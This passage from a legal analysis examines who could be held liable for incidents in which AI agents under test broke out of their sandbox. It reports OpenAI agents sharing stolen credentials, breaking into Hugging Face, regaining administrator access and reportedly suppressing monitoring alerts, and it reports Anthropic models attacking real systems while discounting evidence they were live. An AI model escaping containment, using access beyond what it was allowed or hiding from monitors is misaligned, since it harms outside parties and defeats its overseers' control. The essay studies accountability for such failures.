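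Leaving out two other measures clearly increased the risk, though nobody can show that either would have prevented the break-in. The first was removing the 198 tasks that no model had solved. About 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board were among them, so without them the agents would have had much less reason to cheat. The second was using the instructions and software from OpenAI's products, which OpenAI found in preliminary tests could make such break-ins more than a hundred times rarer. Taken literally, this would mean about seven attackers instead of 700. But one agent found the credentials and shared them with the others, so even seven might have been enough.

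After the discovery, OpenAI did much of what a duty to repress and report would require. It blocked the evaluation, told Hugging Face on 20 July, announced the incident the next day and stopped all use of the research model by 25 July. It also gave METR about 1,300 transcripts, though OpenAI could remove confidential information from METR's report. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that California's law on advanced AI did not require OpenAI to report the hack. A civilian rule with a duty to report would therefore have to name an authority to receive the report.

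### The events of 19 July

On 19 July, agents in ExploitGym runs gained administrator-level access to parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure. Spadaro and Miller both argue that a first malfunction puts a commander on notice, so one might expect OpenAI's supervisors to have been in a much worse position by then than on 7 July. The order of events makes the difference smaller:

- Hugging Face announced on 16 July that it had suffered a security incident.
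- OpenAI contacted it on 17 July, but as a customer asking whether the incident affected OpenAI's data.
- On 19 July, OpenAI received the alert about its own systems and began stopping the runs.
- On 20 July, it found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and compared its findings with Hugging Face's, which revealed the connection.

As far as the record shows, nobody at OpenAI had linked the agents to Hugging Face by the morning of 19 July. The first attack had happened, but it could not serve as notice until someone discovered it. A supervisor knew little more than on 7 July, except that somebody had attacked Hugging Face.

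Someone who knew that the agents had reached the internet in May and broken into one of OpenAI's own services in June might still have asked Hugging Face on 17 July whether OpenAI's systems appeared in its records. They appeared in those records by 20 July, though it is unclear when Hugging Face noticed. An earlier answer might have prevented some of the damage on 19 July, because agents in one run regained administrator access using stolen key material that earlier agents had left behind.

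From 20 July, anyone who restarted the same agents under the same conditions would have known that the agents had attacked an outside company, so later incidents could matter more than the first. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that OpenAI disclosed in October that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts. If the suppression happened after July, the agents' supervisors had much stronger reasons for caution, but they might also have received fewer alerts.

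### The result under three rules

These results apply only to a person who could end the runs. They assume the civilian rule replaces the underlying crime with the defined harm. The separate offence is the one described in "Whether the supervisor answers for the harm or for failing to supervise", which includes specific duties to monitor agents and follow up on warnings.

| Situation | Commander's standard | Civilian standard | Separate offence of failing to supervise |
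|---|---|---|---|
| Restarts the runs on 7 July knowing only of the break-in discovered on 5 July | Probably liable if they restarted without closer monitoring | Probably not liable, because the break-in did not clearly indicate an attack on an outsider | Liable if they skipped a required check |
| Restarts them knowing of all the earlier signs | Liable unless they took reasonable precautions | Arguably liable if they ignored the signs | The same, with a stronger case for a serious penalty |
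| Restarts them without having heard of any sign | Liable only if reasonable inquiries would have uncovered the signs and led to effective precautions | Not liable | Liable if they had a duty to ask and the means to do so |
| Lets the runs continue on 19 July before the alert | Much as on 7 July, with Hugging Face's announcement as a further reason to inquire | Probably not liable without knowing of the connection | Liable for any required check they had missed |
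| Restarts the same agents unchanged after 20 July, and they attack another company | Liable | Probably liable, because they ignored clear information | Liable, though the heavier liability for knowingly allowing harm may fit better |

The commander's standard could apply to several people on 7 July, while the civilian standard would probably apply to none of them unless somebody had put the May and June warnings together. If nobody did, each person would be protected because the information was divided within OpenAI.

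The separate offence would depend less on what people knew, but it would need duties that were clearly defined in advance. Without them, a prosecutor might concentrate on the advice of 27 June, because it is the most visible human decision in the record. That could be unfair to the staff on call, because the public does not know what they had been told, what instructions they had, or whether they could have stopped the run themselves. A duty on the company to combine its warnings and give someone authority to act on them would address more of what went wrong.

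### California's case against the company

California's attorney general sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026. The *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* lists the OpenAI Foundation, OpenAI Group PBC and 100 unidentified "Does" as defendants, but does not name any individual. It calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" on the grounds that OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight.

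The complaint also alleges that OpenAI "ignored or missed" signs that its agents had escaped. The difference may not matter much for a company, but it would decide the case for a civilian superior under Article 28(b), who can be liable for ignoring a clear sign but not for missing one.

The state is suing under California's laws against unfair competition and public nuisance. It asks for court orders to change OpenAI's practices, the surrender of profits from the alleged violations, and penalties of up to $2,500 per violation from each defendant. If the court counted one violation per company for each of the 700 attacking agents, the penalties for the two companies would total $3.5 million. The court might count differently, especially for the separate claim that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards. The orders could matter more to OpenAI than a penalty of that size.

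The complaint alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing. According to Xinhua, OpenAI had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents. *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the state also alleges OpenAI obstructed its investigation. According to Boone, OpenAI says that it has engaged constructively with the attorney general and that the suit singles it out over a challenge every major AI laboratory has identified. This reply could help show that OpenAI's precautions were no worse than its competitors', but it also suggests that the danger was well known.

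As of 5 December 2026, the suit was less than three weeks old and its allegations were unproven. If the state wins, the court can order OpenAI to change its practices without deciding which employee should have stopped the agents. That avoids the problem of divided knowledge, but it might also leave the question of individual responsibility unanswered.

### Anthropic's misconfigured tests

Anthropic, another AI developer, had incidents with a simpler cause. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, September 2026) describes four cases in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet.

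OpenAI's agents had to get around barriers, whereas Anthropic's models had a connection that the test should not have given them. Anthropic's supervisors would have needed only to check that a model could reach nothing but simulated targets before telling it to attack. They would not have needed to predict an unknown flaw or a message board. If a person responsible for that check skipped it, and the check would have revealed the connection, the causal link to the break-ins would be strong.

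The models' instructions described the targets as simulated, so their position resembles that of the sergeant who believes a market is a fuel depot. The comparison is imperfect because Anthropic found that the models had pursued their tasks recklessly and discounted evidence that their surroundings were real. But whoever set up the test would be at fault for the faulty connection even if the models had behaved as well as anyone could expect. Ordinary negligence law already fits that kind of mistake. A rule modelled on command responsibility would add most if someone learned of the first break-in and let another test run without checking the connection.
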